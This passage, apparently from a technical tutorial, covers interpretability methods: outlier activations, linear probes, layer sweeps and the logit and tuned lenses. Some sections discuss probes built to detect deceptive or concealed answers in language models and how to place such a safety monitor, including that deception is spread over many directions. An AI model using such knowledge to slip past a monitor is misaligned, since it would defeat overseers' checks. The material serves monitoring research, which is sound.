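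Which coordinates become large seems to depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds and found no overlap between their three largest coordinates at the sink token. In the version whose checkpoints they followed, the set of three was fixed by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A list of outlier coordinates from one model therefore can't be used to predict those of a separately trained model, although related models can share them. For example, Sun and colleagues report that coordinate 788 is an outlier in Llama 3 8B, and *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports the same for the Llama-3.1 model it examines.

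The norm also becomes more concentrated in a few coordinates during training. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. After dividing by the RMS, the remaining coordinates would have an RMS of about 0.67 at step 16,000 and 0.1 at the end.

McClendon and colleagues also found evidence that Adam sustains these coordinates. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients on the weights that write them were far too weak to balance weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made the gradients strong enough. This fits Elhage and colleagues' explanation, though it doesn't explain why some large coordinates persist while others fade. In a separate 51-million-parameter model, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight-decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would about halve the peak.

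Another explanation for the outliers is that the stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested this by splitting the stream into a scratch stream and an answer stream, and computing the logits only from the answer stream. In a 290-million-parameter model, an outlier still formed in the answer stream. The largest coordinate's average size there was 7.0 times the median coordinate's, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. That coordinate was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average.

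Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function. The experiment suggests that splitting the stream isn't enough to prevent outliers, but it is weaker evidence that a model needs them. In the standard model, the outlier was only 1.01 times as large at the first token as on average, so it was more like a residual sink than a massive activation. Query-key norm also reduced the outlier to 6.8 times the median, and its first-token concentration to 0.13, while perplexity stayed about the same.

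### What one large coordinate does to a vector

Take two vectors a and b with 4,096 coordinates. Both have 1,000 in the first coordinate and only 1s and −1s in the other 4,095, arranged so that these parts are orthogonal. Their cosine similarity is

1,000² / (1,000² + 4,095) = 0.996

Without the first coordinate, the cosine similarity would be 0, so one shared coordinate makes two otherwise unrelated vectors look almost identical. Rotating both vectors would spread the 1,000 over all coordinates, but the cosine similarity would still be 0.996.

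RMSNorm doesn't solve the problem. It divides each vector by its RMS, √(1,004,095 / 4,096) = 15.7, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates from 1 to 0.064 and the distance between the vectors from 90.5 to 5.8. The vectors' cosine similarity stays the same.

If every token has exactly 1,000 in the same coordinate, subtracting the average activation from each vector brings the cosine similarity in this example back to 0. A probe's bias can also offset a constant. Subtracting the average is not enough for coordinates that are large at some tokens and small at others, or that vary widely around a large mean.

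### Which probes are most sensitive

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments* finds that coordinate 788 of Llama-3.1's residual stream holds 32% of the stream's variance at content positions. If the other 4,095 coordinates each had a standard deviation of 1, coordinate 788 would need a standard deviation of about 44 to hold that share.

A **mean-difference probe** subtracts one class's average activation from the other's to get a direction, then scores an activation by its dot product with that direction. Suppose each class has 100 texts, and the class averages truly differ by 1 in an ordinary coordinate but not in the outlier. The averages will typically differ in the outlier coordinate by 44 · √(2/100) = 6.2 by chance. Considering just these two coordinates, the outlier's contribution to the score then varies by 6.2 · 44, or about 274, between texts of the same class, while the true difference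 contributes only 1, so the probe is almost useless. Standardising both coordinates first reduces both the outlier's chance difference and its contribution to the score's variation to about 0.14, so the probe works nearly as well as one trained on the ordinary coordinate alone.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a mean-difference probe to recognise answers that a model knows but conceals. On Gemma 3, which has massive activations despite its sandwich norm, standardising the coordinates raised the probe's recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. A logistic probe on the standardised activations gave similar results.

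**Logistic probes** learn a weight for each coordinate, so they can learn to ignore an outlier. If the weights aren't penalised, standardising doesn't change whether a linear boundary can separate the classes, because the weights and bias can undo it. It does make training easier, since a learning rate small enough for the outlier may be too small for the other coordinates. If squared weights are penalised, standardising also changes which boundary minimises the loss. Without standardising, an ordinary coordinate needs a weight of 1 to move the score by 1 for a typical deviation, but the outlier needs only 1/44. The outlier's penalty is then 1,936 times smaller, so the probe tends to rely on it even if it is a weak predictor.

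**PCA-based probes** reduce the activations to the few directions with the most variance before passing them to the classifier. In the example, the first direction is the outlier coordinate, so discarding the later directions could remove the useful coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* finds that one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance in layers with very large activations, while models without such activations need hundreds of directions to explain as much.

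### Remedies and their costs

**Excluding tokens** from averages and training data is the simplest correction for massive activations. The tokens to exclude are the one at position 0 and any other whose RMS is far above the median at that site. They have to stay in the model's input, because removing the first token makes the next one first. Some excluded tokens may matter, however. For example, a researcher who wants to probe a statement at its final full stop can't exclude full stops. Excluding tokens also doesn't correct for residual sinks.

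**Standardising coordinates** helps with both kinds of outlier. With μᵢ and σᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the training activations at one site, the formula is

x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The test data are standardised with the same μ and σ. A probe with weights w and offset c, trained on standardised activations, gives the same output on raw activations if each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ/σᵢ and the offset becomes c − Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ.

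Standardising also magnifies coordinates that barely vary. If a coordinate's standard deviation is 0.01, its variation becomes 100 times larger, even if it is mostly noise. Massive activations cause another problem because they inflate the standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at one token in a hundred and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the others. Its overall standard deviation is then about 99.5, so standardising shrinks its ordinary variation to about 0.01. It is better to exclude the extreme tokens before computing μ and σ.

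**Clipping** limits extreme values but keeps the tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five coordinates with the highest variance to within three standard deviations before computing its covariance statistics. In the last example, this limit would only reduce the 1,000 to about 308, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Limits based on the median and percentiles avoid this. Clipping is non-linear, so the probe's score is no longer a linear function of the stream, and one can't convert the probe's weights back exactly. Researchers should clip only the copied activations, because clipping the stream while the model runs changes the model's computation. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this often led to near-random outputs.

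**Whitening** also removes correlations between coordinates. With C for the covariance matrix of the activations, it computes

x̃ = C^(−1/2) (x − μ)

After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so a group of outlier coordinates that rise and fall together can't dominate. Whitening requires much more data than standardising. At a width of 4,096, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if it is estimated from 1,000 activations, it has no inverse, because they can vary in at most 999 directions. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes C invertible, but the result then depends on the constant. Whitening also magnifies noise in directions with little variance, which can affect a mean-difference probe more than standardising does.

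Measuring the outliers at the chosen tokens before correcting for them can show whether a correction is needed. In *Latent Performance Profiling*, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, the coordinate with 32% of Llama-3.1's variance at content positions wasn't an outlier at the token where the model begins its decision. A probe that uses only this token may not need a correction, but one that averages over the whole text probably does.

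## Choosing the layer to probe

A model with 32 sequential blocks has 65 stream sites, and a property that a linear probe reads easily at one site may be unreadable at another. Researchers usually look for a good site with a layer sweep, in which they train the same kind of probe at every site and compare the scores. This takes little computation once the activations are on disk. It is harder to choose a layer without overstating the probe's accuracy there, and to judge whether the same choice would suit another model.

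### Running a layer sweep

The property, the token to read and the list of sites should be fixed in advance. The sweep then has four steps:

1. Divide the texts once into training, validation and test data, and keep this division at every site.
2. At each site, standardise the activations, train one probe on the training data and choose its penalty on the validation data.
3. Choose the site with the highest validation score.
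4. Run that one probe on the test data and report its accuracy there.

In a model with 80 blocks, it saves time to probe every fourth block first and then the sites around the peak, including those between attention and MLP.

The training, validation and test sets must not share anything the probe could memorise. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. Each word appeared in several prompts, so they split the data by word, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. If they had split by prompt, the same word could have appeared in both training and testing, and a probe could have given the right count by memorising it.

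Using the same texts at every site also makes the comparison between layers more precise. Suppose two probes disagree on 20 of 200 validation texts, and one is right on 12 of these and the other on 8. Their accuracies differ by 2 points, with a standard error of √20/200, or 2.2 points, so the difference is too small to show which is better. With different texts for each probe and accuracies around 80%, the standard error would be 4 points. Often several neighbouring layers can't be distinguished by this standard. A site in the middle of such a plateau is a safer choice than an isolated peak, which is more likely to be due to chance.

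### How picking the best layer inflates accuracy

Some researchers skip the validation data and report the best layer's test score. Take 80 layers whose probes all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a test set of 200 texts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 · 0.3/200), or 3.24 points. The highest of 80 independent measurements lies on average 2.43 standard errors above the truth, so the best layer would score

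70 + 2.43 · 3.24 = 77.9%

although no layer is better than any other. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the probes face the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.8), or 0.45.

| Errors across layers | Best of 80 on 200 test texts | Best of 80 on 2,000 test texts |
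|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77.9% | 72.5% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 73.5% | 71.1% |

Selecting the best probe inflates its score even when all the probes are useless. If all 80 are guessing between two equally common classes and their errors are independent, the best will score about 58.6% on 200 texts, which looks like a weak signal.

The winning layer's validation score is inflated in the same way, so the reported result should be its test score, which isn't inflated because the test texts played no part in the choice. If there are too few texts for three separate sets, one can hold out a fifth of them for testing, choose the layer by cross-validation within the rest, and repeat this for each fifth. If the chosen layer changes a lot from one round to the next, the data don't support naming a best layer.

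### The middle layers against the last

Many applications take a text's vector from the last layer by default. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks that use one vector per text, such as classification and clustering. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the state-space model Mamba. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last by 2% to 16% on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported gains of at least 2% for Pythia 410M, Mamba 130M and a Llama-type embedding model.

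Skean and colleagues also report that in nearly every task some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are many intermediate layers and only one last layer. If 25 layers were equally good, one of the first 24 would score highest in 96% of tasks by chance. The size of the gains and the averages over 32 tasks are more convincing.

Their explanation is that models trained to predict the next token compress their input halfway up. They measure this with an entropy,

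S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between a prompt's token vectors, divided by their sum. S is low when a few directions dominate. It dips in the middle layers of Pythia but stays fairly high throughout BERT, which sees the whole text at once. However, if raw stream vectors go into the formula, one long vector is enough to cause a dip. Fifty orthogonal vectors of equal length have an entropy of 3.9. Making one of them 100 times as long lowers this to 0.05, although the other 49 haven't changed. Massive activations produce such vectors in the middle layers, so a dip doesn't by itself show that the model has compressed the other tokens.

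*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different profile on tasks from the same benchmark. Scores rise from the early to the middle layers, fall, and then recover near the top. They usually peak in the last few layers, though not consistently in the very last one. Both studies find that the last layer is an unreliable default, but they differ on which layer to use instead.

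Part of the disagreement may come from how each study turns many token vectors into one. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, mostly encoders like BERT, on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1% of runs when they averaged over tokens, but in the late part in 66.8% when they used the special token that BERT-like models put in front of a text. They conclude that "no fixed depth rule transfers".

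For decoder-only models, their results give little reason to avoid the last layer. Across 48 comparisons on multiple-choice questions, the best layer beat the last by 1.6 points on average. This is probably an overestimate, because they chose the best layer using the same scores they used to measure its advantage. The four models they tested, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2.5-0.5B, are also much smaller than those most people probe today.

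### Results for particular properties

Sweeps for a single, well-defined property give clearer results and show that the best layer depends on the property. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style models on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into two or three others. These expand in the same way, and after three rounds the sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. The model must predict the last token from the rest. The intermediate symbols are never in its input, but inferring them makes the prediction easier.

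Parley trained probes on 32,768 sentences to read these hidden symbols after every block. Accuracy for the most abstract symbol levelled off at the middle of the network in both a 6-block and a 12-block model. Accuracy for the missing token kept improving through the second half of the same model. Someone studying the grammar could therefore stop at block 3 of 6, but someone studying the prediction would need to probe a later block.

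The profile also depended on the training data. When every sentence had the same tree shape, a model with three blocks needed only one block for each level of the grammar. Early in training on varied trees, models predicted the missing token from only the one or two tokens before it, and the probe for that token stopped improving after a few blocks. These results come from one small grammar with eight symbols at each level, but they show that the architecture alone doesn't determine the best layer to probe.

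The correctness of an answer seems to become readable in later layers. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used random forests, rather than linear probes, to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly from its activations as it produced the first token of the answer. For all six models, the predictions improved with depth. The table gives their results on TriviaQA. The last column uses statistics of the token predictions decoded at each layer, such as their entropy, combined across all layers.

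| Model | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class | Accuracy, best layer | AUC, best layer | AUC, decoded predictions from all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.699 | 0.759 | 0.647 | 0.790 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.631 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.621 | 0.702 | 0.647 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.616 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.567 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.826 |
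| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.565 | 0.749 | 0.735 | 0.812 |

The headline accuracy of about 75% is only 5 to 22 points better than a baseline that ignores the activations. Choosing the layer by its test score could account for some of that gain. The test set is a fifth of the questions, which is about 1,300 by the main text's count and 2,300 by the appendix's. If these questions had also been used to choose the layer, the best of 32 independent scores would be 1.9 to 2.5 points too high, a large part of Gemma's 5-point gain. Correlation between layers would reduce this error.

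A random forest also tests for something slightly different from a linear probe. It compares single coordinates with thresholds and can combine them non-linearly, so its success doesn't show that correctness lies along one direction. Liu and colleagues found that standardising the coordinates made virtually no difference, as expected for a method that depends only on the order of the values in each coordinate. This finding doesn't apply to linear probes.

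### A layer for a safety monitor

Developers might want to run a probe continuously to flag answers that need checking. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, using arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. This pattern is the main reason to place such a monitor in the middle layers. Accuracy also rose with model size, from chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models to 70–80% on those above 7 billion. It exceeded 90% on versions of these larger models fine-tuned for reasoning.

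Accuracy on balanced data is a poor criterion for the final choice, though. Suppose a probe at one layer catches 90% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, while a probe at another catches 81% and wrongly flags 1%. Both are 90% accurate when half the answers are deceptive. If only 100 in 100,000 answers are deceptive, the first probe flags 10,080 answers, of which 90 are deceptive, and the second flags 1,080, of which 81 are. Most developers would prefer the second layer, and a sweep that ranks layers by the share of deceptive answers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate would find it.

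### When the last layer misleads

In the character-counting experiment, Datta and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models did only a little better. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1". Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

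These percentages aren't directly comparable because the probes covered different numbers of classes for different letters. Few words contain a rare letter more than once, and a probe that only has to separate 0 from 1 gets 50% by guessing. Longer words also tend to contain more of any letter, so a classifier given only the word's length would be a useful baseline. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the models contain information about the count that doesn't appear in their answers.

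Some information is lost between tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens exceeded 90% accuracy in the first layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80% at every layer. Probing every layer at this position alone would have underestimated what the model encodes, even at the best layer.

The rest of the failure happens near the top. When Datta and colleagues decoded the stream into token predictions at each stage, the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew mainly in the last two blocks. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention sublayer added about 9 points of probability to this lead and the last MLP about 8, while in Llama-3.2-3B the last MLP added about 7.5. Datta and colleagues call this suppression, but the lead also grows if a sublayer favours "1" for every word.

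A linear probe on the last layer could still recover the letters in a word, even though that layer's predictions alone would suggest that these models encode nothing about them. The experiment shows a loss in the models' answers, not a collapse in probe accuracy.

### Why layer numbers don't transfer

Layer 16 is halfway through a 32-block model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-block one. Researchers therefore often compare layers by relative depth, the number of blocks completed divided by the total. For example, layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where the truth classifier worked, has a relative depth of 37.5%, the same as layer 30 of an 80-block model.

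Parley's results fit this rule, since the hidden symbol became readable halfway up both the 6-block and the 12-block model. But those models shared a design, a task and a dataset. Relative depth assumes that each stage of the computation occupies the same fraction of the blocks in a deeper model, and some stages don't. For example, the 28-block and 48-block versions of Qwen2.5 both add massive activations in block 4 and cancel them in their last few blocks. That suggests counting early layers from the bottom and late layers from the top, and using relative depth only in between. The layer chosen this way is still only a starting point for a new sweep.

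Parallel blocks complicate the count further. The MLP in a parallel block can't use the output of the same block's attention, so a computation that needs attention, an MLP, attention again and another MLP takes at least four parallel blocks but only two sequential ones. A stack of 28 parallel blocks allows at most 28 such steps in a row, while 32 sequential blocks allow 64. How much this delays a property's appearance in a trained model depends on how many steps the computation needs. Skean and colleagues saw strong middle layers in both Pythia, which is parallel, and Llama 3, which is sequential, so the rough profile can be similar in both designs even though the exact layer may differ.

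Fine-tuning can also change the profile without changing the number of blocks. Skean and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen2.5. A layer chosen on a base model should therefore be checked again on its chat or reasoning version.

### One layer or several

A probe that combines layers avoids the choice. The simplest combination is a weighted average, with one positive weight sₗ for each layer and all weights summing to one. In a pre-norm model, where each block adds some vector uₖ to the stream, this average is

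Σ sₗ xₗ = x₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ, with cₖ = sₖ + sₖ₊₁ + … + sₙ

Because the factors cₖ can only fall with depth, such a mix can never weight block 10's output more than block 3's, however useful block 10 is. Late layers also have longer vectors, which count for more in the mix unless one rescales them first.

Batra and colleagues tested a learned mix of layers on encoders in 191 comparisons. The mix scored 0.683 on average, below both the last layer alone (0.692) and the best single layer (0.715). Since the mix could have put nearly all its weight on the best layer, training seems not to have found good weights.

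Their own method chooses a single layer without any labels, using the shape of the activations and a mild bias towards layers about four-fifths of the way up. It scored 0.697 on the same comparisons. On decoder-only models, it scored only 0.11 points higher than the last layer. It is also limited by not using labels, since it picks the same layer for the same texts whether the labels are about grammar or deception.

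Joining all the layers' vectors into one is more flexible, because a linear probe can then subtract one layer from the next and isolate a single block's output. But with 33 sites of 4,096 coordinates each, the probe has 135,168 weights, and a few thousand texts are too few to fit them without strong regularisation. Liu and colleagues avoided this by reducing each layer to a handful of statistics. These beat the best single layer's activations on AUC in 11 of 12 comparisons across two datasets, but on accuracy each method won six of the 12. The two methods use different features as well as different numbers of layers, so the AUC advantage may not come from combining layers.

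A combined probe is worth using as a monitor if it outperforms single-layer probes on held-out data. Single-layer probes are better for finding where a property becomes readable, because a combined probe's success doesn't identify a layer. Single-layer probes also need activations from only one site at each token.

### Is the information readable, or does the model use it?

A sweep across layers shows where a probe can read a property, but the probe may succeed partly by learning a separate answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang's control task measures this by training a second probe on random labels. For parts of speech, for example, each word gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. Selectivity is the gap between the two probes' accuracies.

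Control tasks can change which layer looks best. Suppose the real probe scores 95% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 16, while the control probe scores 90% and 70%. Layer 2 has higher accuracy, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 23 at layer 16. This pattern is plausible because the lexicality study found word-level features hardest to recover across a broad range of middle layers, where memorising words should also be hardest. However, selectivity penalises a layer for representing words clearly, even if the model relies on word identity. It therefore makes sense to report both accuracy and selectivity for each layer.

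Control tasks only work if the same words appear in training and testing. Datta and colleagues omitted them because no test word occurred in their training data, so memorising words couldn't help the probe. Control tasks have a similar problem with deception probes, since each text usually appears only once. A classifier that uses only surface clues, or a probe on the embedding, is a more informative comparison in that case.

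None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe decodes. In the letter-counting task, for example, the vector at the word's final token cannot affect the answer after the last block, because the model computes the answer from the prompt's final token and no attention sublayer remains to move information between tokens. A probe might decode the count perfectly from that vector, but changing the vector would not change the answer.

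Testing for use requires an intervention. In activation patching, one runs the model on a clean prompt and saves an activation, then inserts it while the model processes a corrupted prompt. Datta and colleagues used pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" and the same sentence with "ada". With Δ for the logit of the clean prompt's correct count minus the average logit of its two strongest rivals, the restored share is

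(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If Δ is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the activation restores half the difference. A negative share means the inserted activation made the correct answer less likely.

Their patches showed that, from the middle layers onwards, information moved from the word and the letter to later tokens. No single attention sublayer carried much of it. The restored shares were below 5% and scattered over many layers. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative share of 10% to 15%. They kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the clean prompt, so these results describe successful counting better than they describe the usual failures.

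A researcher can also intervene on the probe's own direction, by removing it from the stream at the chosen layer:

h′ = h − (w · h) w / ‖w‖²

If removing the probe's direction changes the model's answers more than removing a random direction does, that supports the claim that the model uses the probe's direction. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the model might rely on other directions that encode the same information. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions their probes found and trained new probes on what was left. They counted about 20 directions that encode deception in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. The test therefore has to remove the whole set, and the random control has to remove the same number of directions.

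## Reading intermediate states through the output layer

The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to a stream vector from an earlier layer and returns a probability for every vocabulary token. It needs no labels or training, whereas a probe needs labelled texts and can only find the property that the labels describe. The results are easy to read but easy to over-interpret, and they depend on details of the output stage that differ between model families.

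### Tied and separate matrices

In most current models, the output stage is a final norm, usually of the same kind as those in the blocks, followed by the unembedding. GPT-J also adds a learned bias to each token's logit. A true post-norm model usually has no separate final norm, because its last block already ends with one.

GPT-2 and Gemma have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama 3 8B and Pythia use two separate matrices. Models in the same family can differ. For example, the embeddings are tied in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but not in the 7-billion-parameter one. The `tie_word_embeddings` setting in a model's configuration file specifies whether they are tied. In Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, the second matrix adds 525 million parameters, which would be a larger share of a smaller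 model's total.

Tying affects what a lens shows at the bottom of the stack. If all gains are 1 and Eₜ is the embedding row of token t, the lens on x₀ gives token v the logit

Eᵥ · Eₜ / RMS(Eₜ)

Another token can only score higher than t if its row is longer than Eₜ. The lens on the embedding of "bank" will therefore usually return "bank". This result follows from the shared matrix and isn't a prediction of the next word. Apart from the division, the score is symmetric, so "Obama" scores as high after "Barack" as "Barack" does after "Obama". A tied model can only distinguish these two orders through its blocks. With separate matrices, the direct path from embedding to unembedding can encode which tokens tend to follow which, as Elhage and colleagues showed for models with no blocks.

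### Soft caps and centring

Gemma 2 adds a step between the unembedding and the softmax, a soft cap that limits each logit z:

capped z = 30 · tanh(z / 30)

Small logits hardly change (3 becomes 2.99), but 60 becomes 28.9, and no logit can exceed 30. The function always increases, so the order of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between large logits shrink. Around z = 30, a small gap shrinks to 42% of its size.

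The cap matters for centring the unembedding, which subtracts the average row ū of U from every row. With h for the normalised vector, this lowers every logit at a position by the same number, k = ū · h. Without a cap, the softmax cancels it:

e^(zᵥ − k) / Σ e^(z_w − k) = e^(zᵥ) / Σ e^(z_w)

In the four-coordinate example, the average row is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and centring changes the logits of A and B from 2.4 and 1.2 to 0.6 and −0.6. A's probability is 0.77 both before and after. The reason for centring, according to TransformerLens, is that a component that adds the same amount to every logit looks important in the raw logits even though it has no effect on the prediction.

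With a cap, the constant no longer cancels, because tanh compresses large logits more than small ones. Suppose a model has two vocabulary tokens, uses Gemma 2's cap and computes logits of 32 and 30. The cap turns them into 23.6 and 22.8, so the first token has a probability of 0.69. Centring before the cap gives 1 and −1, which the cap leaves almost unchanged, and the probability rises to 0.88. The centring function's documentation says centring leaves log-probabilities unchanged and doesn't mention caps. For Gemma 2, a researcher should switch centring off with `center_unembed=False`.

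### The logit lens step by step

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post. For a pre-norm model, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and copy the stream vector h at the chosen layer and token.
2. Apply the model's final norm to h, including the gain and any bias, with the RMS (or mean and standard deviation) computed from h itself.
3. Multiply by U, then add the output bias or apply the soft cap if the model has one.
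4. Apply the softmax and record the top tokens, or the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicts.

After the last block, the procedure must reproduce the model's real output, which provides a check on the code. The lens at each token gives a prediction for the next token, so in "The cat sat", the output at "cat" should be compared with "sat".

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2026, a revised and retitled version of their 2025 study) point out that reading an intermediate state h through the output layer of a pre-norm model is the same as setting the outputs of all later sublayers to zero. The residual stream is a running sum, so if nothing more is added, h reaches the final norm unchanged. The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, though the later blocks may change that prediction completely.

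### With or without the final norm

Published formulas differ on whether to apply the final norm (step 2). *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) includes it. Liu and colleagues write the lens as U · h, and *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the unembedding followed by a softmax. These shorter versions may just be simplified descriptions of code that does apply the norm, but anyone who implements them literally will get different results.

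How different depends on which part of the norm is missing. RMSNorm with all gains at 1 only divides h by a positive number, and that number carries through the matrix multiplication:

U · (h / RMS(h)) = (U · h) / RMS(h)

This divides every logit by the same amount, so the order of the tokens can't change. The gain g is different. Token v's logit becomes

Σ Uᵥᵢ gᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h)

and a large gain on coordinate i favours tokens with a large weight Uᵥᵢ there. The example shows both effects on the stream after attention, x₁ = (2, −1, 0, 2), with the same two rows of U as before, (1, 0, 1, 0) for A and (0, −1, 0, 1) for B:

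| Calculation | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| RMSNorm, all gains 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.34 |
| RMSNorm, gain of 2 on the first coordinate | 2.67 | 2 | 0.66 |

If the model's final norm has that gain of 2, only the last row is correct, and leaving out the norm puts the wrong token first. Folding the gain into U also gives the last row, as long as the division by the RMS remains. LayerNorm can also change the order of the tokens by subtracting the mean. Here the mean is 0.75. The weights in A's row sum to 2 and those in B's sum to 0, so subtracting the mean lowers A's score by 1.5 before the division and leaves B's unchanged.

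Omitting the division by the RMS distorts the probabilities even when the tokens are ranked correctly. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 0.1 after normalisation. If there are no other tokens, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.52. If the residual stream has an RMS of 50 at that layer, the raw logits differ by 5 and the probability becomes 0.99. The stream tends to grow with depth in pre-norm models, so a plot made without the norm would show the model becoming more confident even if the normalised vector never changed. This distortion affects entropy and probability thresholds but not token rank.

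### Why early layers decode badly

Training only requires U to work on the last stream vector, so an early block can write information in directions that later blocks can use but that U maps to irrelevant tokens or to none in particular. Tokens with massive activations are also difficult to read, because they all have nearly the same normalised vector in the middle layers. The lens therefore returns nearly the same tokens for each of them, whatever the text.

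Gupta and colleagues demonstrate the problem by sorting vocabulary tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. In the early layers, the logit lens's top-ranked token is usually not among the 1,000 most common. They suspect this is because there are tens of thousands of less common tokens, so a lens that decodes little more than noise will usually rank one of them first. In Pythia-6.9B, the lens also gave common tokens far less probability in early layers than the final output did, and this gap narrowed with depth.

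For this reason, Gurgurov and colleagues use only the last ten layers. They asked five models to transliterate about 130 words from one script into another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appeared in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari pieces. To measure how common this is, they counted the generation steps at which such a Latin piece had a probability above 0.1, a threshold that depends on correct normalisation. Latin pieces appeared at a noticeable rate in the upper layers of all five models. Gurgurov and colleagues treat this as evidence that the Latin form can be decoded, but not as direct evidence that the model uses it as an intermediate step.

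The lens can also return only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a concept without its own token will be missing or appear only in fragments. For example, Llama-2's tokenizer has single tokens for Devanagari characters, but Llama-3's splits them into bytes, which makes the output hard to read even when the decoding works.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer ℓ, they train a square matrix Aℓ and a vector bℓ, together called a translator, and apply the logit lens to the result:

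TunedLens(h) = U · Norm(Aℓ h + bℓ)

If Aℓ is the identity matrix and bℓ is zero, this is the ordinary logit lens. With other values, the translator can rotate, stretch and shift the early vectors so that they suit U. The model itself stays fixed. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ)

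over many ordinary texts. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so the texts need no labels. In the example with gains of 1, the final output gives A and B probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, and the logit lens on x₁ gives 0.34 and 0.66. The divergence is 0.39, and training would push it towards 0.

At a width of 4,096, one translator has 16.8 million parameters, and a set for 32 layers has 537 million, so researchers often download trained translators. A downloaded translator has to match both the model and the way the model's weights were processed. For example, a translator trained on GPT-2's raw stream will generally give wrong results once TransformerLens has removed the stream's mean.

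The extra training doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues used statistics from each lens to predict whether answers were correct, and the prediction accuracies on TriviaQA differed by at most 0.004 in the three Llama models where they tried both lenses.

### What a trained map can supply

A translator may add information that the layer doesn't contain. In the four-coordinate example, the MLP adds (2, −1, 2, −1) to x₁. If it added the same vector in every text, training could set the translator's bias b to that vector, and the tuned lens would give token A a probability of 0.77 before the MLP has run. The logit lens at the same site ranks token B above token A. In a real model, b can learn the average of what later blocks add, and the translator's matrix A can learn whatever part of their output is a linear function of h. If a layer encodes "France" and later blocks look up the capital, the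 translator may learn part of that lookup.

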